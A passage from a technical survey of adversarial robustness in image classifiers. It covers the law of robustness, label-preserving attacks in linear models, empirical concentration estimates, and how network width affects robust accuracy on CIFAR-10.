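The argument is short when the labels are coin tosses of $+1$ and $-1$. The outputs of a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ concentrate around their average, so at least one of the outputs $+1$ and $-1$ must have a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. About half of the training examples carry each label, so the chance that this function fits all of them is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants.

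A family with $N$ parameters of bounded size contains infinitely many functions, but roughly $e^N$ of them, again ignoring logarithms, are enough to come close to all the rest. The chance that any of them fits the data is then at most about

$$e^{N}\cdot e^{-nd/L^2},$$

which is negligible unless $N$ is at least $nd/L^2$. Concentration of measure alone gave bounds that do not contain $N$. Here $N$ enters because a larger family offers more chances to fit noise smoothly.

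The bound is essentially the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke put a smooth bump of height $y_i$ around each training input and add the bumps up. In high dimension the inputs are far enough apart that the bumps don't overlap, so the sum fits every label with a constant $L$. Storing the inputs and labels takes $n(d+1)$ numbers. A fresh input is usually far from every training point, so the function returns zero there and doesn't predict the label.

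### How large is nd?

The value of $nd$ for real images depends heavily on what one counts as a dimension.

| | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images $n$ | 60,000 | 14 million |
| Values per image $d$ | 784 | About 200,000 |
| $nd$ | 47 million | 2.8 trillion |
| Estimated intrinsic dimension | About 10 | About 40 |
| $n$ times intrinsic dimension | 600,000 | 560 million |
| Parameters suggested by Bubeck and Sellke | 1 to 10 million | 10 to 100 billion |

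Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so images have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels. Isoperimetry can still hold on a curved surface in pixel space, and the surface's dimension then replaces $d$. The surface's scale also matters, because a $d$-dimensional sphere of radius $r<1$ concentrates as tightly as a unit sphere of dimension $d/r^2$. Bubeck and Sellke therefore use effective dimensions larger than estimates of the images' intrinsic dimension but well below the pixel count.

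Their figure for MNIST is close to the sizes at which networks in earlier experiments became robust. For ImageNet, they suggest that robust models may not have existed yet because the robustly trained networks of the time, with 100 million to a billion parameters, were too small. They rightly call the comparison highly speculative. The prediction for ImageNet varies by a factor of 5,000 depending on whether it uses the intrinsic dimension or the pixel count, and the low end lies within the range of networks that already existed. The theorem also concerns $\ell_2$ smoothness and training error, while the MNIST experiments measured robust test accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

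### Other distributions, networks and measures of robustness

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the strong assumption of isoperimetry and prove that $L$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{n/N}$ for any distribution on a bounded space. They suggest that about $n$ parameters may then be enough, instead of $nd$. A weaker lower bound can't establish that, and they stress that their condition is necessary but not sufficient. They also show that $L$ is at least of order $n^{1/d}$ for any model, however many parameters it has. For 60,000 examples, $n^{1/d}$ is 3.0 in ten dimensions but only 1.01 in 784, so this bound matters only when there are few dimensions or an extremely large number of examples.

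*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the full $\sqrt{nd/N}$ for some distributions with heavier tails than a Gaussian, such as those with independent Laplace coordinates, under an extra condition on the model family.

The bounded-weight assumption matters because a few unbounded weights can describe far too many functions. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that, up to one logarithmic factor, the law holds without this assumption for two-layer networks with piecewise linear activations. These networks compute functions that are linear except for kinks along hyperplanes. Kinks on different hyperplanes can't cancel, so a small $L$ limits the size of each one. Smooth fitting then takes about one neuron per training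 example. The bound depends on the number of distinct kinks, so duplicate neurons add parameters without relaxing it.

For classifiers, the Lipschitz constant is a poor measure, since halving the score halves $L$ and changes no answer. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead. For a classifier that fits noisy labels, they show that this distance is at most of order

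$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{nd}}$$

when inputs have a typical length of 1, $N$ is at least $n$ and $d$ is large. They describe classifiers with $N\approx n$ as unstable, because the limit is then of order $1/\sqrt d$. In a single Gaussian cloud, however, $1/\sqrt d$ is one standard deviation of the noise, and no classifier that splits the cloud evenly has an average distance much greater than that. The limit is more informative for mixtures of well-separated clouds, to which they say their results extend. They also report that the distance grows with network width on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

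Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust error on new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this question theoretically. Suppose the label noise has variance 0.25, a model fits the training labels with a mean squared error of 0.04, and an attacker can shift the model's output by at most $L\varepsilon=0.1$. The model's robust training error is then at most $(\sqrt{0.04}+0.1)^2=0.09$. Its error on new inputs is at least 0.25, because no model can predict fresh noise. A smooth model that has fitted noise therefore has much lower robust error on its training data than on new inputs.

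Their analysis gives lower bounds on $L$ that do not contain $N$, and a parameter count appears in them only with further assumptions such as isoperimetry. They ran no experiments. The link between having $nd$ parameters and low robust error therefore remains unproved.

### Why the results do not contradict each other

The law gives a minimum $L$ for any model that fits noisy labels, but it doesn't imply that training finds a model close to that minimum. In the example with a million weak coordinates, the minimum is about $\sqrt{n/N}=0.03$, leaving out constants. (The strong coordinate alone has half of the total variance, so the effective dimension is only about 1.) The interpolator's Lipschitz constant is 15.8, even though it is the smoothest linear function that fits the labels. As Hao and Zhang claim, their theorem disproves a conjecture suggested by the law, that benign overfitting in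 a large model should also improve robustness. The theorem doesn't disprove the law itself.

Different units account for much of the remaining disagreement. Hassani and Javanmard use inputs of typical length $\sqrt d$, whereas Bubeck and Sellke scale them to length 1. In the longer units, every Lipschitz constant is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$, and the law becomes

$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac nN}.$$

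The target function $\beta\cdot x$ has $L=1$ in these units, so the law allows a network as smooth as the target once $N$ is a moderate multiple of $n$. It gives no reason to expect further benefit from increasing $N$ beyond that. Hassani and Javanmard find their best sizes at finite values of $N/n$, which is consistent with this.

The meaning of a constant $L$ also depends on the units. If $L=1$ for inputs of length 1, the outputs on a single Gaussian cloud in 3,072 dimensions typically vary by at most 0.018. Such a function gives nearly the same output on all new inputs, and it can match labels of $+1$ and $-1$ only with bumps around the training points. In a mixture, it can take a different value on each cloud, so a constant $L$ still allows useful predictions.

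A model also does not have to fit the noise. Adversarial training with squared error normally leaves some error on the training examples, because the attacker can shift any prediction that depends on the input. Peng and Yang point out that this is why Hassani and Javanmard's networks do not interpolate. Bubeck and Sellke themselves suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, which would avoid the need for a large model. They note that experiments had already found that early stopping helps.

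The two-Gaussian model has a small classifier that does this, the sign of $\mu\cdot x$, which has $d$ weights however large the training set is. In the earlier example with $\sigma=1$, $\|\mu\|_2=3$ and an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, this classifier is optimal under attack but mislabels 0.13% of clean examples, or about 1,350 in a training set of a million. To fit those as well without its score changing any faster, a model would need a number of parameters roughly proportional to $n$.

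## Attacks that leave the true class unchanged

In the earlier example with $\|\mu\|_2=3$, $\sigma=1$ and an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, an attacker raises even the optimal classifier's error from 0.13% to 2.3% by moving inputs along $\mu$ towards the other class. It is therefore odd to say the attack fooled the classifier.

Robust error counts both this event and a different one, in which the attacker changes the model's answer by altering something that has no bearing on the class. For example, an attacker might alter a photograph of a panda so that a network calls it something else, even though it still plainly shows a panda. If robust error rises with the number of parameters, we would like to know which event is responsible.

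### Holding the true score fixed

In *On the existence of consistent adversarial attacks in high-dimensional linear classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) distinguish changing the classifier's answer from changing the true class. Their inputs come from a single Gaussian, and each input $x$ has a true score $w_\star\cdot x$. In the simplest case, the label is the sign of that score. In the noisy version, the score sets the probability of each label. A learned classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. They call an attack that adds $\delta$ to the input consistent if it changes the classifier's answer but leaves the true score unchanged, so that $w_\star\cdot\delta=0$.

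They compare three errors:

- The robust error is the usual one, with any perturbation inside the budget.
- The consistent robust error allows only perturbations with $w_\star\cdot\delta=0$.
- The consistent boundary error allows the same perturbations, but counts only inputs that the classifier had right before the attack.

Each error restricts the one before it, so the boundary error is never larger than the consistent robust error, which is never larger than the robust error. Leaving the input alone also keeps the true score fixed, so the consistent robust error includes every mistake on clean inputs:

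$$\text{consistent robust error}=\text{standard error}+\text{consistent boundary error}.$$

The two terms on the right can move in opposite directions.

### The part of the weights an attacker can exploit

An unrestricted $\ell_2$ attacker pushes along $w$ and shifts the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. Now let $\theta$ be the angle between $w$ and $w_\star$, and split $w$ into a part parallel to $w_\star$ and an orthogonal part $w_\perp$ of length $\|w\|_2\sin\theta$. If $w_\star\cdot\delta=0$, the parallel part contributes nothing, so

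$$|w\cdot\delta|=|w_\perp\cdot\delta|\le\varepsilon\|w\|_2\sin\theta,$$

and the attacker reaches this limit by pushing along $w_\perp$. Holding the true score fixed therefore has the same effect as cutting the budget from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon\sin\theta$. A consistent attack on $x$ exists exactly when $x$ lies within that distance of the classifier's boundary. The argument makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed.

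A perfectly aligned classifier has $\sin\theta=0$, and no consistent attack on it exists at any budget. The table gives the exact errors for isotropic Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and a budget of one standard deviation.

| $\cos\theta$ | Standard error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 36.3% | 69.6% | 74.5% |
| 0.8 | 20.5% | 29.2% | 49.7% | 69.4% |
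| 0.99 | 4.5% | 7.7% | 12.2% | 68.3% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.3% |

Replacing a poor classifier with a perfect one lowers the robust error by only six points, to 68.3%. That 68.3% is the share of inputs within one standard deviation of the true boundary, and an attacker can push any of them into the other class.

For other norms, the length of $w_\perp$ gives way to

$$\min_\kappa\|w-\kappa w_\star\|_q.$$

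Subtracting $\kappa w_\star$ from $w$ doesn't change $w\cdot\delta$, so Hölder's inequality gives an upper bound on $w\cdot\delta$ for every $\kappa$. The attacker can reach the smallest of these bounds.

### Same score or same class?

Requiring an attack to keep the score fixed is stricter than requiring it to keep the true class fixed. The definition rules out attacks that move an input towards the true boundary without crossing it.

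With noiseless labels and $\cos\theta=0.99$, the classifier's boundary and the true boundary are 8 degrees apart, leaving a thin wedge on either side where the classifier is wrong. An attacker with a budget of one standard deviation who must preserve only the true class can push 52% of the inputs that were originally classified correctly into these wedges. The attacker's success rate is 7.7% when the score must stay fixed and 64% when neither the class nor the score has to stay fixed.

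So whether the consistent errors vanish near perfect alignment depends on the definition, though there is a good case for the stricter one. Unlike the perturbed image that still plainly shows a panda, most inputs pushed into the wedge end up very close to the true boundary, where a slightly larger push would change their class.

### Why high dimension makes these attacks easy to find

For isotropic Gaussian inputs, the signed distance to the classifier's boundary is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. A consistent attack therefore exists with probability

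$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sin\theta\right)-1.$$

Vilucchio and colleagues scale the inputs to a typical length of 1, so $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$ and the argument becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\sin\theta$. The table uses a perturbation budget of a tenth of the input's length.

| $\cos\theta$ | $d=100$ | $d=3072$ | $d=150{,}528$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 98% | 100% |
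| 0.99 | 11% | 57% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a fixed budget, the probability approaches one as $d$ grows unless the alignment is perfect. As with the concentration bounds, though, the dimension affects the probability only through the length of the input. A tenth of that length is one standard deviation at $d=100$ and 39 standard deviations at $d=150{,}528$.

When the variances differ, the share of inputs with a consistent attack also depends on which coordinates carry the misaligned weight. Suppose 1,024 coordinates have variances proportional to $1, \frac12, \frac13$ and so on, with an average of 1, and $w_\star$ points along the first. With $\cos\theta=0.5$ and a budget of 1, a consistent attack exists for 9.3% of inputs if $w_\perp$ is spread over the next ten coordinates, and for 11.7% if it is spread over the remaining 1,013, where inputs vary less. Benign overfitting reduced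 robustness in the same way, by putting weight on directions in which clean inputs vary little.

### Finite data leaves a gap for every learner

Perfect alignment would need unlimited data. For the averaging rule on this single cloud,

$$\sin^2\theta=\frac{\pi}{2n/d+\pi}.$$

With 1, 10 and 100 examples per coordinate, $\sin\theta$ is 0.78, 0.37 and 0.12. An attacker with a budget of one standard deviation then finds a consistent attack on 57%, 29% and 10% of inputs.

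A better estimator would do better, but a counting argument sets a limit for all of them. Given the training inputs, $n$ labels can form at most $2^n$ patterns, so a learner has at most $2^n$ possible answers. The directions within an angle $\theta$ of any one answer fill a share of the sphere no larger than about $\sin^d\theta$. If $w_\star$ could point anywhere, the answers can cover most of the possibilities only if $2^n\sin^d\theta$ is at least about 1, which means

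$$\sin\theta\gtrsim2^{-n/d}.$$

With one example per coordinate, $\sin\theta$ is at least one half, and a consistent attack within one standard deviation exists for at least 38% of inputs. These lower bounds are optimistic, since real estimators do much worse when data is plentiful, but they stay above zero at every fixed $n/d$. If the budget is a fixed fraction of the input's length, the probability of a consistent attack approaches one as $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, even for the best estimator. Only more examples per coordinate or prior knowledge of $w_\star$ can lower these bounds, regardless of computing power.

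### More features, with the attacker held fixed

To study overparameterisation, Vilucchio and colleagues use a latent-variable model. The label depends on $d$ hidden coordinates $z$ through the sign of $w_\star\cdot z$. The learner never sees $z$. It sees $N$ features

$$x=Fz+u,$$

where $F$ is a fixed matrix and $u$ is independent noise, and it fits one weight per feature. When $N\ge d$, the first $d$ features are the hidden coordinates plus noise and the rest are pure noise. Each hidden coordinate has variance $1/d$ and each noise term has variance $1/N$. Adding features thus gives the learner more weights to fit and also a cleaner view of $z$. They report similar behaviour when $F$ is a random matrix that blends the hidden coordinates.

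In the proportional limit, fitting this model is equivalent to training the second layer of a random-features network, with $u$ representing the nonlinear part of the features. The attacker can perturb $z$ by $\delta$ but cannot change the noise, and a consistent attack must satisfy $w_\star\cdot\delta=0$. Weight on the pure-noise features therefore does not help the attacker, though it makes the score noisier.

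They trained classifiers adversarially, tuning the training budget and the ridge penalty, and solved for the limiting errors as $N/n$ varied. Over the range they plot, the consistent boundary error rises with $N/n$ and the consistent robust error falls, more quickly when there is more data. The standard error is the difference between the two, so it must fall by more than the boundary error rises. They describe the ordinary robust error as roughly constant for large $N/n$ in one place and as increasing in another.

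The averaging rule shows the same directions, and we can work out every number for it by hand. The table uses two examples per hidden coordinate and an $\ell_2$ budget of one standard deviation of $z$. The last column is the share of all inputs, whether classified correctly or not, whose answer a consistent attack can flip.

| $N/n$ | Standard error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error | Robust error | Inputs within reach |
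|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 23.2% | 58.6% | 64.9% | 42% |
| 2 | 28.8% | 27.1% | 56.0% | 67.2% | 46% |
| 10 | 24.6% | 30.2% | 54.8% | 69.3% | 48% |
| No limit | 23.1% | 31.4% | 54.5% | 70.1% | 49% |

Boundary error rises partly because a classifier with more features gets more inputs right before the attack, so an attacker has more correct answers to turn into errors. The last column shows that the attack also becomes more effective. As the noise in the score averages out, the score's spread shrinks, and the same attack moves the score further relative to that spread.

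Vilucchio and colleagues write in their 2025 abstract that vulnerability to label-preserving perturbations grows as models become more overparameterised. This is true of the boundary error, but the larger model has a lower consistent robust error, which is the relevant measure when the goal is to classify correctly as often as possible under label-preserving attacks. They make this distinction in their conclusion and warn against treating overparameterisation as simply harmful.

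All three errors fall as the amount of training data $n$ grows, but the curves for different numbers of features cross, so no single degree of overparameterisation is best for every training set size.

### The predicted reversal at extreme sizes

A later version of the paper adds a proposition for very large $N$ with $n/d$ fixed. It predicts that both trends reverse, so the consistent robust error rises with $N$ and the boundary error falls. The proof expands the errors in powers of $\sqrt{d/N}$. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ standard deviations, the consistent robust error approaches $\Phi(\varepsilon)$ from below, and the boundary error approaches $\Phi(\varepsilon)-\frac12$ from above.

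The problem with this limit is that it gives a standard error of one half at $\varepsilon=0$, so the trained classifier would be guessing. But extra features bring the learner closer to observing $z$ exactly, and with two examples per coordinate, even the averaging rule mislabels only 23.1% of inputs in the limit. At a budget of one standard deviation, the averaging rule's consistent robust error is 54.5%, while the expansion gives 84%. A large ridge penalty makes training choose nearly the same direction as averaging, so a well-tuned classifier can't be that much worse than averaging.

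The expansion assumes that alignment with $w_\star$ goes to zero as $N$ grows, but this does not seem to happen in the model as defined. No simulation supports the reversal either. The trends over the finite range don't depend on the expansion, since Vilucchio and colleagues checked them against simulations with 500 hidden coordinates.

### A ReLU network and two image datasets

They then replaced the linear classifier with a two-layer ReLU network of 256 hidden units, keeping the same latent model with $d=1000$. The number of features ran from 1,000 to 16,000, with two, three or four examples per hidden coordinate. They attacked the network with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the loss and then returns to the allowed set, and they enforced $w_\star\cdot\delta=0$ at every step. The $\ell_2$ budget of 0.05 is about 1.6 standard deviations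 of $z$. As the number of features grew, the robust and consistent boundary errors rose and the consistent robust error fell.

This shows that the pattern does not require a linear classifier. It is weaker evidence about network size, because the hidden layer always had 256 units. The network gained parameters only because it received more input features, which also carried more information about $z$. Testing the effect of size alone would require widening the network while keeping the inputs fixed.

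The image experiments used handwritten 0s and 1s from MNIST, and sandals and ankle boots from FashionMNIST. The true score of a real image is unknown, so Vilucchio and colleagues constructed one. They turned each image into 784 random Fourier features (sines and cosines of random projections), trained a linear classifier on those, and used its predictions as the true labels. They then trained a second classifier on noisy features, as in the latent model. The boundary error again rose with the number of features. The consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data, so a larger model did not reliably reduce it.

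These attacks perturb the Fourier features rather than the pixels, and the true rule is linear by construction. The inputs are more realistic than Gaussian data, but the task is still artificial.

### What carries over to two Gaussian clouds

A perturbed input in the two-Gaussian model has no true label, but it does have a true score. For isotropic noise, the log-odds of the positive class are $2\mu\cdot x/\sigma^2$ when the classes are balanced, so $\mu$ takes the place of $w_\star$. The geometry needs no further change, because it never used the distribution of the inputs. For a linear classifier at an angle $\theta$ to $\mu$, the consistent robust error under $\ell_2$ attack is

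$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|_2\cos\theta-\varepsilon\sin\theta}{\sigma}\right).$$

When attacks must leave the true class unchanged, the optimal classifier's robust error equals its standard error. The whole increase from 0.13% to 2.3% in the opening example comes from attacks that move inputs towards the other class.

Limited training data, by contrast, makes a classifier vulnerable to label-preserving perturbations. Take $\|\mu\|_2=\sigma=1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and one training example per coordinate, where averaging gives a weight vector at 45 degrees to $\mu$. The resulting classifier has a standard error of 24.0%, a consistent robust error of 36.2% and a robust error of 41.8%. With unlimited data these fall to 15.9%, 15.9% and 30.9%. The additional data completely removes the label-preserving part of the vulnerability and leaves the label-changing part. In the earlier example with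 a million coordinates and a single training example, restricting the $\ell_\infty$ attacker to label-preserving perturbations makes almost no difference, and the robust error stays at practically 100%.

The choice of error measure can also change which classifier looks better. In the worked example with $\mu=(2,1)$ and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1, the classifier that uses only the first coordinate had a lower robust error than $w=(2,1)$, 15.9% against 18.6%. If the attacker must keep $2\delta_1+\delta_2=0$, the first coordinate can move by at most one half, so the first classifier's error is 6.7%, while that of $w=(2,1)$ is 1.3%, the same as with no attack. Training for the lowest robust error gives up some protection against label-preserving attacks in order to resist attacks that change the true score.

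The probabilities for a single cloud do not apply to well-separated clouds, because almost no inputs lie near the boundary. With $\|\mu\|_2=3$ and $\varepsilon=1$, a consistent attack would succeed on half of all inputs only if the learned weights were at least 72 degrees off. Separation also makes learning easier: Dohmatob (2024), in *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, notes that it improves the achievable excess robust error from order $d/n$ to order $1/n$. ("Consistent" in that title has its statistical sense, that the error approaches the optimum as data accumulates.) The trends with $N/n$ come from the single-cloud model, and Vilucchio and colleagues do not derive them for a mixture.

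## Tests on image classifiers

No formula gives the lowest possible robust error on photographs, so several groups have estimated it from samples of images. The networks of the time had far higher robust error than these estimates, and the excess may come from the amount of training data, the number of parameters or the training method.

### Error regions that barely grow

Concentration of measure can explain a network's vulnerability only if every error region of a given size grows quickly when we add all points within the attacker's perturbation limit $\varepsilon$. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this on real images by searching for a region that grows slowly. The region had to contain at least a chosen share of the images, such as 5%, with as few other images as possible within $\varepsilon$ of it. If a classifier erred only in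 a slowly growing region, its robust error would be close to its clean error, so concentration could not explain a much higher robust error.

The search must be limited to simple regions, because a complicated region can avoid the images in the sample and still lie close to new ones. This happened when the researchers tried regions defined by a neural network. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, they grouped the training images into dense clusters, drew a box around each cluster and used everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then counted the test images in the region before and after enlarging it.

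Prescott and colleagues repeated the search with half-spaces, the slowest-growing regions for round Gaussian clouds under $\ell_2$ attacks. They took candidates from the directions in which the images vary most, because images are spread thinly along those directions and few lie close to any one boundary. They tested both methods on a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, where the exact answer is known. A region with 5% of the probability must grow to at least 26.0% when the $\ell_\infty$ budget is one standard deviation. The best region grew to 26.4% in the half-space search and 89.8% in the box search, so searching with boxes can make data look far more concentrated than it is.

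The table gives the lowest robust errors that the two searches found on images. The MNIST regions contain at least 1% of the images and the CIFAR-10 regions at least 5%. These minimums are roughly the error rates of good classifiers on unperturbed images.

| Images | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 9.9% | 2.0% |
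| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their results with two adversarially trained networks by Madry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network had a robust error of 53.0% and a clean error of 12.7%. The best box region with a similar clean error had a robust error of 29.2%, so concentration left a large part of the network's error unexplained. On MNIST at 0.3, the network's robust error was 10.7% and the box region's was 8.3%. This gap was much smaller only because the regions were boxes. The half-space result of 1.8% shows that the network was further from the limit than the box result suggested.

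The CIFAR-10 half-space grows only from 5.2% to 6.3% at the usual budget. A half-space in a Gaussian cloud would grow this slowly if the budget were about 0.09 standard deviations. Photographs probably differ so much in broad features, such as overall brightness, that changing every pixel by 3% of the scale moves an image only slightly by comparison.

Apart from a small sampling error, a better search could only lower these figures, which would strengthen the case against concentration. But the imagined classifier correctly labels every image outside its small error region, and Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody may be able to learn such a classifier. The estimates also ignore attacks that push an image into another true class, so they don't measure how close together the classes are.

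### Images that an attacker could make identical

The optimal-transport theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues measures how close two classes are by pairing inputs, one from each class, that an attacker can make identical because they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. They applied it to MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 (the handwritten 3s and 7s in MNIST). A matching algorithm finds the largest possible number of pairs that share no image, which sets the minimum error.

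For $\ell_2$ attacks, adversarially trained networks had a higher robust error than this minimum, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Training no longer converged above a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on FashionMNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 had the lowest limit, although its two classes were the best separated of the three datasets by this measure.

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the minimum robust error was zero at almost every budget tested. On CIFAR-10 it stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, which is about six times the usual 8/255. Taken at face value, this result means that some classifier could label all 4,000 of these images correctly under attack at the usual budget.

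However, a small sample can make classes look much better separated than they are. In the two-Gaussian model with $\sigma=1$, $\|\mu\|_2=3$ and 3,072 dimensions, two inputs from opposite classes are typically 79 apart, and the closest such pair among 2,000 inputs from each class is about 74 apart. The matching calculation would give a minimum error of zero for $\ell_2$ budgets up to about 37, whereas the true minimum reaches one half at a budget of 3. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than this noise, so the problem should be milder for them, but the zeros for CIFAR-10 are still weak evidence about images outside the sample. The half-space estimates avoid this problem because Prescott and colleagues measured the growth of a simple region on 30,000 images they had not used to choose it.

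### What random noise predicts

Ford and colleagues asked whether adversarial examples are closer to an image than a network's error rate on noisy copies of it would suggest. For a linear model, the distance to the nearest error is 2.33 times the noise level that causes errors 1% of the time. They found this noise level for each test image, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. They tested ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy images, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10.

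Most images fell close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors farther from the images than predicted. So a nearly flat decision boundary with the same error rate in noise would also produce these short distances, and a folded boundary isn't needed to explain them.

In one example, an ImageNet network mistakes 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. Those copies lie at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 31 from the original. The linear formula predicts that the nearest image misclassified as a poodle is 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024. A prediction based on one wrong label can therefore greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

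A second test compared the networks with the isoperimetric bound. The noisy copies of a single photograph form one Gaussian cloud, so the isoperimetric inequality applies exactly, whatever the distribution of photographs. For five networks, Ford and colleagues measured the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error and found it close to the maximum the inequality allows.

Concentration thus accounts well for the distance from noisy copies to errors, once we know the error rate in noise. It doesn't explain why networks make so many more errors in noise than people do. Training on noisy images helps only partly. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of up to 0.15 per coordinate reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images but only 77.5% on test images with the same kind of noise. This gap suggests too little training data, as did the similar gap under adversarial attack.

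The adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception to the link between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks. It resisted small perturbations but handled noise no better than it did without adversarial training. A network that rounds pixels to black or white would behave this way, because strong noise can push a pixel past the midpoint.

### Robust accuracy since 2018

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on each image. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues) reports that the best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench rose from 44% for the network of Madry and colleagues to 71% for one by Peng and colleagues. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues then reached 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

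The half-space estimate allows a robust accuracy of 94% at the usual budget, so about 20 points of the remaining error are not due to concentration. Some of that error may still be unavoidable under the leaderboard's rules, which count every change of answer as an error even if the attack has changed what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that fooled their best network, and estimated from this small test that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer matched their original labels. This estimate implies that people fail on about four in ten of the images that fool the network, if they get all the others right.

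A realistic ceiling at this budget is therefore nearer 90% than 94%, and the best network of 2024 was 16 points below it. We can't determine from the leaderboard what closed the earlier part of the gap. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the best models are often very large networks from industrial labs with a lot of computing power, and such models differ from their predecessors in several ways at once.

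### Widening a network during adversarial training

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, varied the width of a network and kept its depth and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images fixed. They used a 34-layer WideResNet at 1, 5 and 10 times its basic width. The number of weights grows with the square of the width, from about half a million to 46 million, so even the smallest network has more weights than there are training images.

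Their main method was TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, when an attack changes the network's output. People had usually tuned $\lambda$ on a small network and then used the same value for large ones. The table compares the customary value of 6 with the best value for each width. The last column gives the boundary error, which is the share of images that the network classified correctly before the attack but not after it.

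| Width | $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 47.8% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 54.5% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 54.2% | 30.7% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.8% | 48.0% | 25.8% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.6% | 55.6% | 26.0% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.2% | 56.4% | 25.8% |

With the penalty fixed, boundary error rises with width, but robust accuracy still improves overall. Vilucchio and colleagues found the same pattern in their latent-variable model. When Wu and colleagues tuned the penalty for each width, boundary error stopped rising. The widest network then beat the narrowest by 8.4 points in both clean and robust accuracy, so the entire gain in robust accuracy came from classifying more clean images correctly.

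Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbation. They base this on perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under attack, whether or not that label is correct. At $\lambda=6$, stability falls from 69.3% to 68.3% and then 67.3% as the network widens.

This measure counts a wrong answer in the network's favor if the attack leaves it unchanged. We can calculate from the published accuracies that this happened for 87% to 91% of the images that the network had misclassified before the attack. The standard attack pushes an image away from its true label, so it seldom changes a wrong answer. A wider network makes fewer mistakes, so its score gains less from them. Among correctly classified images, the share that withstood the attack was 63% at width 1 and 64% at widths 5 and 10.

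Wu and colleagues also tested the original form of adversarial training, and those results support their conclusion more strongly. At its usual setting, the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack fell from 62% at width 1 to 59% at widths 5 and 10. Robust accuracy still rose from 48.0% to 50.1% between the narrowest and widest networks, because the gain in clean accuracy outweighed this drop.

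They also give a theoretical reason for wider networks to be less stable. In a simplified network whose weights stay close to their random starting values, they prove that the slope of the loss is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$, where $m$ is the width and $H$ the depth. An upper bound that grows with width doesn't imply that the slope itself grows. Their measurements are better evidence. During training with a fixed penalty, the largest slope they found near each training image was generally higher in wider networks.

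### How the choice of attack can reverse a trend

The table shows that the apparent slight drop in robust accuracy between width 5 and width 10 at $\lambda=6$, which looks like the start of a harmful effect of size, depends on the attack. Each of the four attacks searches for errors in a different way. CIFAR-100 is a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, width 5 | CIFAR-10, width 10 | CIFAR-100, width 5 | CIFAR-100, width 10 |
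|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 54.5% | 54.2% | 30.7% | 30.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53.1% | 54.0% | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary | 52.1% | 52.7% | 26.0% | 27.0% |
| Square | 56.8% | 57.6% | 30.1% | 30.5% |

The wider network does worse only under projected gradient descent. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack finds the most errors in every column, and under it the wider network does better on both datasets. A study that used only projected gradient descent would therefore report that excess width hurts, though any of the other attacks would have led to the opposite conclusion.

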